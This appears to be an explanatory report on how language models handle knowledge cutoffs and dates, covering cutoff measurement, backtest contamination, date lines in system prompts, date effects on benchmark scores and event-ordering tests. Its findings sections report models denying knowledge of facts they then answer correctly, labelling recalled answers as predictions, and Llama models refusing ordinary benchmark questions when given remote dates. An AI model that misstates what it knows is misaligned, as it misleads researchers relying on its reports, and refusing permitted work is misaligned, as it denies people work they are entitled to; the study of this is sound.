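Of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, 22 had scores that dropped more than once as the events became more recent. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model first learned from a large body of text ending in early 2023 and then from a smaller amount of later text.

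Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores 0, its average on the questions it answered was 1.75 in both periods (1.25/0.713 and 0.93/0.532), so the whole drop in its overall score, from 1.25 to 0.93, came from answering less often. It may have had less information about the later events and correctly declined, or its post-training may have made it more cautious about recent events. These scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives a fall from 0.77 to 0.28, so its answers did become much worse.

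Eleven of the 35 models, from nine developers, also have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023. A shared source of text that ended or became thinner around then explains this better than the end of a training stage, because nine developers are unlikely to have all finished one in the same week. The questions may also have become harder, but that can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 show no drop at that point.

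*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which tested models on questions made from daily news, found a similar pattern. Every model's performance fell faster from around September 2021, the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, regardless of the model's own cutoff. The paper suggests two possible causes but tests neither. Widely used text collections may contain more material from before that date, and after ChatGPT became popular, many websites began to block the programs that collect training text.

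A user who needs reliable facts should be careful with anything after the first drop. A researcher who needs a model with no information about a period should instead start from the last drop, since a model that scores 0.93 out of 2 still has a lot of that information. Anthropic's two published cutoffs allow a similar distinction.

### Why models place their cutoff too early

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. Some of their results:

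| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
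| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Developers stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of these gave an earlier date, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Compared with the last measured drop, about 20 of 34 self-reports were too early and nine were too late. The nine include all four Llama models, which repeated Meta's stated date even though their scores had fallen months before it. They probably got the date from their post-training or their prompt, so the match is not independent evidence that the date is right.

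The usual explanation for why models report cutoffs that are too early is that people keep writing about a month for years after it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that every month eventually gets 1,000 pages, 400 of them straight away and another 25 in each of the next 24 months. A model trained on everything available at the end of December 2023 would have 1,000 pages about December 2021, 700 about December 2022 and 400 about December 2023. If it estimated its cutoff from the amount of text about each month, its estimate would be too early.

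Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation, that training text covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. The old Wikipedia versions in RedPajama show directly that training text can be much older than its cutoff, but they are outdated copies of existing articles and don't show that reports of new events are missing. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that accuracy on dated events fell as the cutoff approached, and suggests that newer events appear less often in training text, though it did not count how often they appear.

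*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports contrary evidence. It extracted many facts from GPT-4o mini and counted the years in them. Later years appeared steadily more often up to 2023, which appeared 549 times, while 2024 appeared only 75 times. The growth of the web may therefore outweigh the delay in writing about recent events. Counts by year can't rule out a shortage in the last few months of training data, but they make thin coverage an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o mini's self-reported cutoff of October 2021.

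There is less support for the claim that thin coverage causes the early self-reports. None of these studies compares the amount of training text about each month with the date a model gives. Models may also copy the date from other assistants. Gemini 2.0 Flash, both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021, which was GPT-3.5's stated cutoff. Gemini's scores did not drop until June 2024, so a lack of recent text probably doesn't explain its answer. Many of ChatGPT's replies ended up on the web after its release, and later models could have learned September 2021 as the date an assistant gives. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b may give an early date because its post-training made it very conservative about what it claims to know.

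If the training data contains little text about the months just before the cutoff, a model would probably report a cutoff some months too early. A model that copies an old date from its training text would give that date however recent the rest of the text was. Both may occur, but errors of two or three years look more like copying.

### Comparing answers with claims to know

A self-reported cutoff gives one date for all of a model's knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which individual facts they knew. Its benchmark, FinDendro, is meant for people who backtest financial forecasts, meaning they run a forecasting method on past data and compare its predictions with what happened.

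FinDendro has 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. All use the values published at the time and not later revisions. Each fact appears in three tasks:

- The value task asks for the fact and offers several answers. For inflation in June 2023, these were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
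- The claim task offers each answer twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it does not and is guessing. One version asks the model to recall the value and another asks it to predict the value.
- The dated-prediction task repeats the "predict" version but first tells the model to assume that today is the last day of the previous month, and to answer as it would on that date.

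A model could score well without remembering anything by assuming that nothing changes. In 47% of the numerical facts, the answer closest to the previous month's value was correct, so Qian and colleagues left these facts out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so for rate outcomes they averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and no change. A model that always chose "unchanged" would then score a third. These controls left 1,007 numerical facts with four options each and 333 rate outcomes with three, so random guessing would score about 27%.

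In the table below, the claims come from the "recall" version and accuracy comes from the value task.

| Model | Correct (controlled facts) | Claimed to know (all facts) | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
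| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The gap between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure covers only the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226. Other figures in the study imply that GPT-5 claimed to know roughly 45% of the controlled facts, which is still far below 76%.

The 61% figure, however, understates the problem because it includes facts from after GPT-5's knowledge ended. On earlier facts it said it did not know, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% on later ones. If guessing alone would get 33% right, a rough correction gives (0.75 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.63, so GPT-5 had usable information about roughly three in five of the earlier facts it said it did not know.

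A model that says it doesn't know a fact but picks the right answer from a list isn't necessarily being dishonest. A person who can't state Intel's closing price for January 2021 might still recognise $55.51 among four options, and could reasonably say "I don't know". GPT-5 said it did not know this price and chose the correct one. Of the three kinds of fact, share prices had the widest gap between correct answers and claimed knowledge, with GPT-5 correct on 59% and claiming to know 5%. This is still a problem for anyone running a backtest, because even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to spoil a forecast.

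The claims are somewhat informative. When GPT-5 claimed to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time. Part of the difference between 95% and 61% arises because it denied knowing every controlled fact from after its knowledge ended, but an 18-point gap remains among facts from the same period. The two small Qwen models had the opposite problem, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

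### Different cutoffs for different subjects

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge and its claims to know ended. They set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. Knowledge ends in the last quarter for which accuracy, measured over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Claims end in the last quarter for which the model claims to know at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

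| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 accurately identified where its knowledge ended, but was often wrong about which earlier facts it knew. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, but it still claimed to know financial facts from the next seven quarters. Its stated cutoff is ten quarters after its measured cutoff.

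These dates are approximate. Two quarters contain only about 60 controlled facts, so chance can easily move the accuracy by six points. When Qian and colleagues lowered both thresholds from a half to a third, the gap between knowledge and claims stayed at six or seven quarters for Llama but grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o.

The cutoff date also depends on the subject. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found drops for the same Llama model in February and September 2023, around two years after its knowledge of financial figures ended. A major news story appears on thousands of pages, while few people write about a particular month's exchange rate. The tests also differ in other ways, so the two-year gap is imprecise, but a cutoff measured on news would be a poor guide for a test about share prices.

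### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

Researchers running a backtest often tell the model to answer as if it were some earlier date. When Qian and colleagues did this, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The share fell from 63% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, again with almost no change in accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 46%.

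GPT-5 was arguably following its instructions, since someone living in May 2023 would not have known June's inflation figure. But the instruction did not remove the figure from the model's weights. For the period before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later facts, its accuracy was 39%. A researcher who believed the labels would estimate the model's forecasting accuracy at more than twice what it was on outcomes it could not have known.

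### Choosing a period for a backtest

A backtest is free of look-ahead bias only if the model has no information about the outcomes. A stated cutoff cannot guarantee this, partly because developers' dates conflict. Anthropic's *Models overview* gave January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data and August 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff, but Anthropic wrote on its help page that the model "was trained on data up until August 2025". A researcher who relied on the help page could treat five months of possible training data as unseen.

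A model can also have information from after its stated cutoff date, even when that date is correct. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, reports that some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's training data ends in about May 2025, according to DeepSeek's documentation. It also cites an outside test of the model's behaviour, which gave a cutoff estimate of July.

Paleka and colleagues found a less certain case in GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. They asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt said its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. They caution that in October the press was already discussing a visit, so the model could have guessed the date.

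A stated cutoff that is too early does more harm than one that is too late. If a model's knowledge extends past the stated date, a test that starts from that date includes outcomes covered by the model's training data. Self-reported cutoffs are usually too early, so tests that start from them are likely to have this problem. If the model's knowledge ends before the stated date, as with Llama 3.3 70B, the researcher loses some usable data but avoids contamination.

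Asking a model about each fact separately does not solve the problem either. Qian and colleagues tried keeping only the facts that a model labeled as unknown. For GPT-5, this kept 46% of the controlled facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff, and it could still answer questions about three quarters of those facts.

Measuring the cutoff is better, but the result is an average. GPT-5 scored 33% on later facts that it denied knowing, slightly above the 27% expected from guessing. The difference could come from following trends, but an average near chance doesn't rule out that the model has information about some of the outcomes.

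The safest test period therefore begins after the model's release date, as long as its weights have not changed since and its prompt contains no later facts. This may leave only a few months of data, too few to separate skill from luck. A researcher who needs a longer period can measure the cutoff on dated facts from the same subject, leave a gap of several months after the last drop in accuracy, and publish the measurement with the results. A researcher could also use models trained only on old text, but the ones in FinDendro were so small that they scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

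## Telling a model the date, or teaching it to estimate the date

The simplest remedy for a model that treats its training cutoff as the present is to give it today's date. If the software can't do that, the model can look up the date with a tool or estimate it from its cutoff. Developers can also train a model to answer with the most recent information it learned, although this doesn't show how much time has passed since its cutoff.

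### A date in the system prompt

A developer can tell a model the date by adding one line to the system prompt, filled in from a computer's clock. In June 2025, tanaikech tested Google's Gemini through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model (*Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, 2025). Without a date in the prompt, Gemini replied that it could not give the current date, only its knowledge cutoff. When the script put the current time in the system instruction, Gemini used the correct date.

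Whether a user gets this line depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page from spring 2026, Claude's website and mobile apps use a system prompt to supply the current date at the start of every conversation, but these prompts do not apply to the API.

Anthropic has also moved the date within the prompt. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the date in its second sentence. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gives it only once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that this position suits caching. A provider can process the start of a prompt once and reuse the result until the text changes, so a date near the top would force it to reprocess most of the prompt whenever the date changed.

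The Fable 5.1 prompt, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, also explains how to use the date. It gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and tells the model to answer like a well-informed person from that month speaking to someone on the current date. For questions about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot check. Stating both dates is sensible because models usually give too early a date when asked for their own cutoff.

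Anthropic's prompt of 30 October 2026 for Claude Opus 5, a model with a reliable cutoff at the end of May, also covers some later events. It includes a notice that the company suspended access to two other models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. The notice adds that it is Claude's only source for these events. Without the notice, the model might tell a user that the suspension never happened.

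These published instructions are incomplete. By late 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* gave one version of the instructions for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used when search is on.

Open models usually come with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges the system message and the user's messages into the text the model reads. Many templates insert a date automatically, but *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. Llama 3.1's template does not read the clock, so it inserts 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. The templates for IBM's Granite 3.3 and Mistral Small put the date in a default system message, so a developer who replaces that message also removes the date.

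A prompt can also contain two conflicting dates. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a February 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, describes a developer's test of a scheduling assistant on saved search results. The developer told several models to behave as though the date were 6 February. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February with high confidence, which the developer attributed to OpenAI adding its own date to the prompt. Anyone who sets a date through a company's API should therefore check that it worked by asking the model for the date.

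### Clocks and search tools

A date at the top of a conversation can become outdated if the conversation or task lasts for days. A clock tool, a small program that returns the current time when the model calls it, avoids this. But a model that already treats 2024 as the present might not call it, so the instructions should specify when to check, for example before calculating an age, a deadline or the time since an event.

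Even with the right date, a model lacks facts from after its cutoff, such as the name of a new prime minister. Web search can supply them, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results. The blood lead question is an example of one that a model may not recognise, since nothing in it suggests that the answer changed in 2024. Search also works better when the model has the date. A model that assumes it is 2024 may add "2024" to a search for the latest safety limits and find the old ones.

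In its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to call a tool that could supply missing information, for example by searching or checking a calendar, before asking the user for it.

### Training a model to use its latest knowledge

In early 2024, when date lines and search were less common, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tried to correct outdated answers through training (*Set the Clock*). They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions that did not mention a year, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 70B had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

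They tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, and put five worked examples with 2022 answers in front.
- **Fine-tuning to one year.** They trained the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and left all dates out of the prompts. They chose questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up.
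- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each training question, they found the latest year for which the model could give the right answer. They then trained it to name that year before answering.

They scored the answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last column, an answer gets credit if it was right in any year from 2000 to 2023.

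| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2022 answers | Score on the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The original model's two scores are so far apart because it often gave answers that had once been right. Fine-tuning raised its score on 2022 answers by 62%, and prompting did almost as well. Ordinary instruction training did not help. Tülu 2 70B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2.

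The improvement does not seem to come from facts in the training questions, because Zhao and colleagues found that it was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. Training on the same kind of question with answers from random years did not shift the model's answers towards the present, so learning the answer format was not enough to produce the improvement.

Fine-tuning works even when the user mentions no date, whereas a date in the prompt usually doesn't change the associative year. Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers closer to its cutoff, but a model tuned to 2022 still answers as of 2022 when someone uses it in 2026. To account for the time after its cutoff, the model still needs to be told the date or to estimate it.

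### Estimating the date from the cutoff

A model with no date and no tools can still make a reasonable guess. It cannot be in use before its release, and people will probably use it for a year or more afterwards. Suppose they use it equally often on every day for *L* months after release. Then

best guess = training cutoff + months from cutoff to release + *L*/2

standard deviation = *L*/√12.

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the conversation dates are spread around the best guess.

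Claude Sonnet 4 gives April 2024 as its cutoff, while Anthropic states January 2025. The company released it on 22 May 2025, four months after the stated cutoff. If people use it for a year, the average conversation takes place 4 + 6 = 10 months after the stated cutoff, in about November 2025. That is 19 months after the date the model gives. With longer use, the best guess moves later and becomes less certain:

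| Months in use | Best guess | Months after stated cutoff | Months after self-reported cutoff | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of conversations | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | November 2025 | 10 | 19 | 3.5 months | June 2025 to May 2026 | 2025 (61%) |
| 18 | February 2026 | 13 | 22 | 5.2 months | June 2025 to October 2026 | 2026 (59%) |
| 24 | May 2026 | 16 | 25 | 6.9 months | June 2025 to April 2027 | 2026 (50%) |
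| 36 | November 2026 | 22 | 31 | 10.4 months | July 2025 to March 2028 | 2026 or 2027 (33% each) |

Each extra month of use moves the best guess half a month later. Almost all the added uncertainty is at the late end, because the release date fixes the early end. If the model is used for 12 months, 2025 is the best single answer to "what year is it?", but it would be wrong in 39% of conversations. The model should therefore label its answer as an estimate.

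In practice, a model's use is not spread so evenly over time. Many people switch to a newer model soon after it comes out, which makes earlier dates more likely, while some software keeps calling an old model for years.

A model also can't learn its own release date from its training text, because the release comes later. It has to estimate the gap between its training cutoff and its release from earlier models, whose gaps vary. In dates collected by Pęzik and colleagues, the gap is about one month for Kimi K2 and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. If Claude Sonnet 4 treated every gap from 1 to 13 months as equally likely, the average would be seven months. Adding six months, the midpoint of a year of use, would put its best guess for the present at 13 months after the stated cutoff, or February 2026. The standard deviation would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 months.

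The same calculation from the self-reported cutoff of April 2024 gives May 2025, which is the month of release and so too early for nearly every conversation. The cutoff is the easiest part of the estimate to correct, because a developer can state it in one sentence of the system prompt.

The conversation may contain further evidence of the date. Suppose people use the model for 24 months and a user mentions something that happened on 1 March 2026. This rules out all earlier dates and moves the midpoint of the possible dates from May to October 2026. The true date is probably somewhat earlier than October, because people mention recent events more often than old ones.

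The Fable 5.1 prompt has no rule for estimating a missing date, and Claude's apps don't need one because the software fills in the date. A developer whose software cannot supply a date could write: "Your training data ends in January 2025. If you see no later date, assume that about a year has passed. If someone asks for the date, give your best estimate and say that it is an estimate." The arithmetic supports this instruction, but a developer should check how well a given model follows it by measuring the declarative year with and without the instruction.

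### How much the date changes test results

A date in the prompt can also change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues measured this on six open models, with 96 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions, here from four subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions about a text) and HumanEval (programming). They changed only the date. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a run with the same date and settings gave identical text.

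They compared every pair of nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. For each combination of model and benchmark, they calculated the average share of answers that switched between right and wrong. The median across the 24 combinations was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. The overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. For example, if four of 96 answers go from right to wrong and two go from wrong to right, about 6% of the answers switch but the score falls by about two points.

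In one case, Llama 3.2 3B had to find the zeros of *x*² + 1 in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. When told the date was 10 February 2025, it calculated 1 + 1 = 2 and answered that there were no zeros. When told it was 12 February, it found the correct answer, *x* = 1.

Moving the date by a single day switched a median of 4.3% of answers. This is about as many as changing the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes at once, which switched 4.2%. The averages for each model show that the size of the change in date often makes no difference:

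| Model | Two plausible dates | Consecutive days | Different batch size | Answers with any change in wording, two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

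In the last four models, changing the date by one day switched as many answers as changing it by months or years. These models are probably not reasoning about time. A small change in the prompt slightly alters the probabilities of the next tokens, which is enough to switch the answer when two options were already close. The two Llama models switched about half as many answers between consecutive days as between two plausible dates, so the date itself seems to affect their answers. January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B about five times as much as its median date did.

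The date poses a particular problem in a prompt because it changes every day without anyone editing the test. Zahran and colleagues do not claim that it is more disruptive than other harmless text.

Some changes were larger than the typical two points. The median gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring plausible dates was 6.2 points. The largest gap was 24 points, for gpt-oss-20b on IFEval, which scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another. These pairs were selected for their large gaps, and gpt-oss-20b often failed to finish its answers on IFEval. No plausible date caused a statistically significant loss compared with the baseline date in any model.

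### Why remote dates hurt the Llama models

The researchers also searched all years for the most damaging dates. Only the two Llama models had statistically significant losses, all with dates far from the present:

| Model and benchmark | Date | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 |
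| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 |

Most of the loss came from refusals. When told the date was in 3846, Llama 3.1 8B got 36 MMLU questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 33 of those replies contained typical refusal phrases. For Llama 3.2 3B, Zahran and colleagues read all 41 answers on MMLU and IFEval that became wrong when the model was given either of two dates in 1963. They counted 25 refusals, ten ordinary mistakes and six replies that broke a formatting rule by first commenting on the date. In one of the six, the model had been told not to use commas but broke that rule by objecting that "July 1, 1963" was not a valid date.

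Most of the knowledge needed for the answers was still in the model. When the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of having Llama 3.2 3B write a reply, its MMLU score dropped by 5.2 points at the 1941 date, rather than 18.8.

An obvious explanation is that the prompt contradicts itself. Both Llama templates state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date, so a date in 1941 implies that the model has knowledge from the future. Changing the stated cutoff to 1900 removed the MMLU loss at that date entirely. But changing it to 3000 also reduced the loss, to 7.3 points, although 1941 was still before the cutoff. The exact date matters too. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on 17 January 3846 and nothing on 14 July of the same year. The other four templates also state a cutoff, and those models showed no such refusals on the benchmarks. The contradiction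 is therefore only part of the cause. (Models that openly disbelieve a date are a separate problem, which comes up again in safety testing.)

A real test is unlikely to run with the date set to 1941 or 3846. A faulty clock is more likely to report 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, and those dates changed scores by at most about six points in either direction. For an ordinary test, the bigger concern is that individual answers switch from day to day.

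### Fixing, logging and reporting the date

None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers on experiments with models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen named the type of graphics processor and ten gave the setting that controls randomness in the output, but none gave the date in the prompt.

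A tester should first set the date explicitly. Some templates have an option for this, and with others the tester can replace the system prompt or edit the template. The date should fit any saved documents or search results in the test. A test of how a product behaves today should use a date close to today's.

Next, the tester should save the complete text that the model receives, because the date in it may differ from the date of the run. Saved prompts from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, show that Llama 3.2 3B was given the date 26 July 2024 in a run on 27 September. If the model is behind a company's API, the tester cannot see the complete text, but can ask the model for the date at the start of each run and save the reply.

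Published results should include the date given to the model, along with the model version and other settings. Using a fixed date makes a run repeatable, but the score still depends partly on which date the tester chose. A tester who wants to claim that one model beats another by two points should repeat the comparison with several plausible dates and report the range of results.

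## Testing whether a model can order events and spot impossible combinations

A model that has been told today's date can still put two past events in the wrong order. Researchers test for this by asking the model whether a scene is possible, having it sort a list of events, or checking which period it links a fact to. In 2025, GPT-5 could put American presidents in order without a mistake, but it struggled with puzzles that combined less familiar dates with calendar clues.

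### Yes-or-no questions

The question about an iPhone at Iwo Jima comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of language model tests. In its anachronisms task, a model reads a short scene and must say whether anything in it is out of its time. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked a date or failed to compare the dates. A model might also reject the scene correctly without comparing any dates, just because the words "iPhone" and "1945" seldom appear together.

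Papers With Code 2's table of past results, *Word Sense Disambiguation on BIG-bench (Anachronisms)*, lists accuracies of 56.4% for DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and 69.1% for its Chinchilla (2022). Each model was given five worked examples first. Guessing would get about half the answers right.

More recent scores are hard to interpret. *Beyond Confidence* tested 12 models on 150 of the questions and found an average accuracy of 69%, the same as Chinchilla's. But the 12 range from Claude 4.5 Sonnet down to models with three or four billion weights, so the average reveals little about the best ones. The format may also have lowered the scores. Each reply had to begin with the answer, followed by a description of the model's feelings and seven ratings of the task. A model without a separate reasoning phase therefore had to answer before it could write down any dates.

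### Sorting events the model can already date

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman applied their date check to historical events as well as presidents. They started with more than 1,000 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the twentieth century and kept 100 that GPT-4.1 dated correctly, one per year. They drew random lists of different lengths from these events and asked GPT-4.1 to put each list in chronological order, with 20 trials for each length.

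| Events in list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's tau | Normalised Cayley distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Kendall's tau compares every possible pair of events. If a list of *n* events has *C* pairs in the right order and *D* pairs in the wrong order,

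τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

A perfect list scores 1 and a fully reversed one scores −1. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps that would repair the list. Dividing it by *n* − 1, the most swaps a list can ever need, gives the normalised version. (The study sometimes describes these as swaps between neighbours, but its formula allows a swap between any two items.)

Suppose the true order is A B C D E and a model swaps B and C. Nine of the ten pairs of events are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. One swap restores the true order, so the normalised Cayley distance is 1/4 = 0.25. The model's list differs from the true order, so its exact-match score is 0.

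The study also uses Spearman's correlation, which squares the distance *d* between each event's true and given position:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For the swap of B and C, Σ*d*² is 2 and the result is 0.9. Other mistakes affect the measures quite differently:

| Model's order | Kendall | Spearman | Normalised Cayley | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A C B D E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
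| E B C D A | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B C D E A | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a list of five events, swapping the first and last puts seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order, but one swap repairs it. Moving the first event to the end keeps the other four in order, but repairing that list takes four swaps, the maximum. A high Cayley distance can therefore exaggerate how badly a list is ordered. GPT-4.1's Cayley distance of 0.91 for 100 events is close to the average for a random order, about 0.96, even though the model put 83% of the pairs in the right order.

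Kendall's tau also helps to explain why perfect lists disappear so quickly as lists get longer. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, which is about 6% for lists of five, ten and twenty events, but these lists contain 10, 45 and 190 pairs. If every pair had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a list of five would be perfect 54% of the time, a list of ten 6% of the time and a list of twenty almost never. Pairs in a list are not independent, but these estimates are close to the observed 45%, 10% and 0%. Up to 20 events, then, GPT-4.1 produced fewer perfect lists because it had more chances to make a mistake, not because it got noticeably worse at comparing dates. With 100 events it did get worse, putting 17% of pairs in the wrong order.

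Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman repeated the test with 24 events spread over nearly two thousand years, most of them at least 50 years apart. GPT-4.1 ordered 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists perfectly. They conclude that wide gaps make sorting easier, but with 20 trials, the rise from 45% to 55% on five-event lists is a difference of only two lists.

### Reciting a list instead of sorting it

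GPT-4.1 did better with short lists of American presidents, ordering 87% of five-name lists perfectly. With longer lists, it left out at least one president, most often James Polk, in 42 of 200 trials and added at least one in 64.

Given the full list of 43 presidents, GPT-4.1 put the names in almost perfect order, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00, but 19 of its 20 replies contained an extra name and none was an exact match. The only presidents missing from the list were Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whom the study had left out because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 was probably reproducing the complete list it had learned instead of sorting the one in the prompt.

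Recitation also explains why a random selection of 20 presidents was harder to order than all 43. The training text contained the full sequence many times, but probably never that particular selection. The study excluded missing and extra names before calculating the correlations, so a high correlation shows only that the remaining names were close to the correct order. A tester should report the missing and extra names as well.

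### What reasoning effort changes

GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Because the model and the prompts stay the same, changing this setting gives a fairly clean test of what reasoning contributes. The table shows the share of president lists in perfect order:

| Names | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, medium or high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
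| 5 | 87% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 36% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 9% | 20% | 95% | 100% |
| 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With minimal effort, GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4.1 on most lengths. Low effort was enough to remove nearly all the mistakes.

An excerpt from the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests how this works. Given 30 names, Claude listed the presidents with their years in office, marked those that were "not on the list", and copied out the rest in order. Once the dates are written out, the sorting is mostly copying, but a model that has to begin its answer immediately has no such list to work from.

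The results for Claude are less certain than those for GPT-5 because the study reports conflicting figures for Claude. The main text gives it a perfect score at every length when it uses extended thinking, its reasoning phase, but an appendix table shows its score falling to 90% at ten names and 55% at 43.

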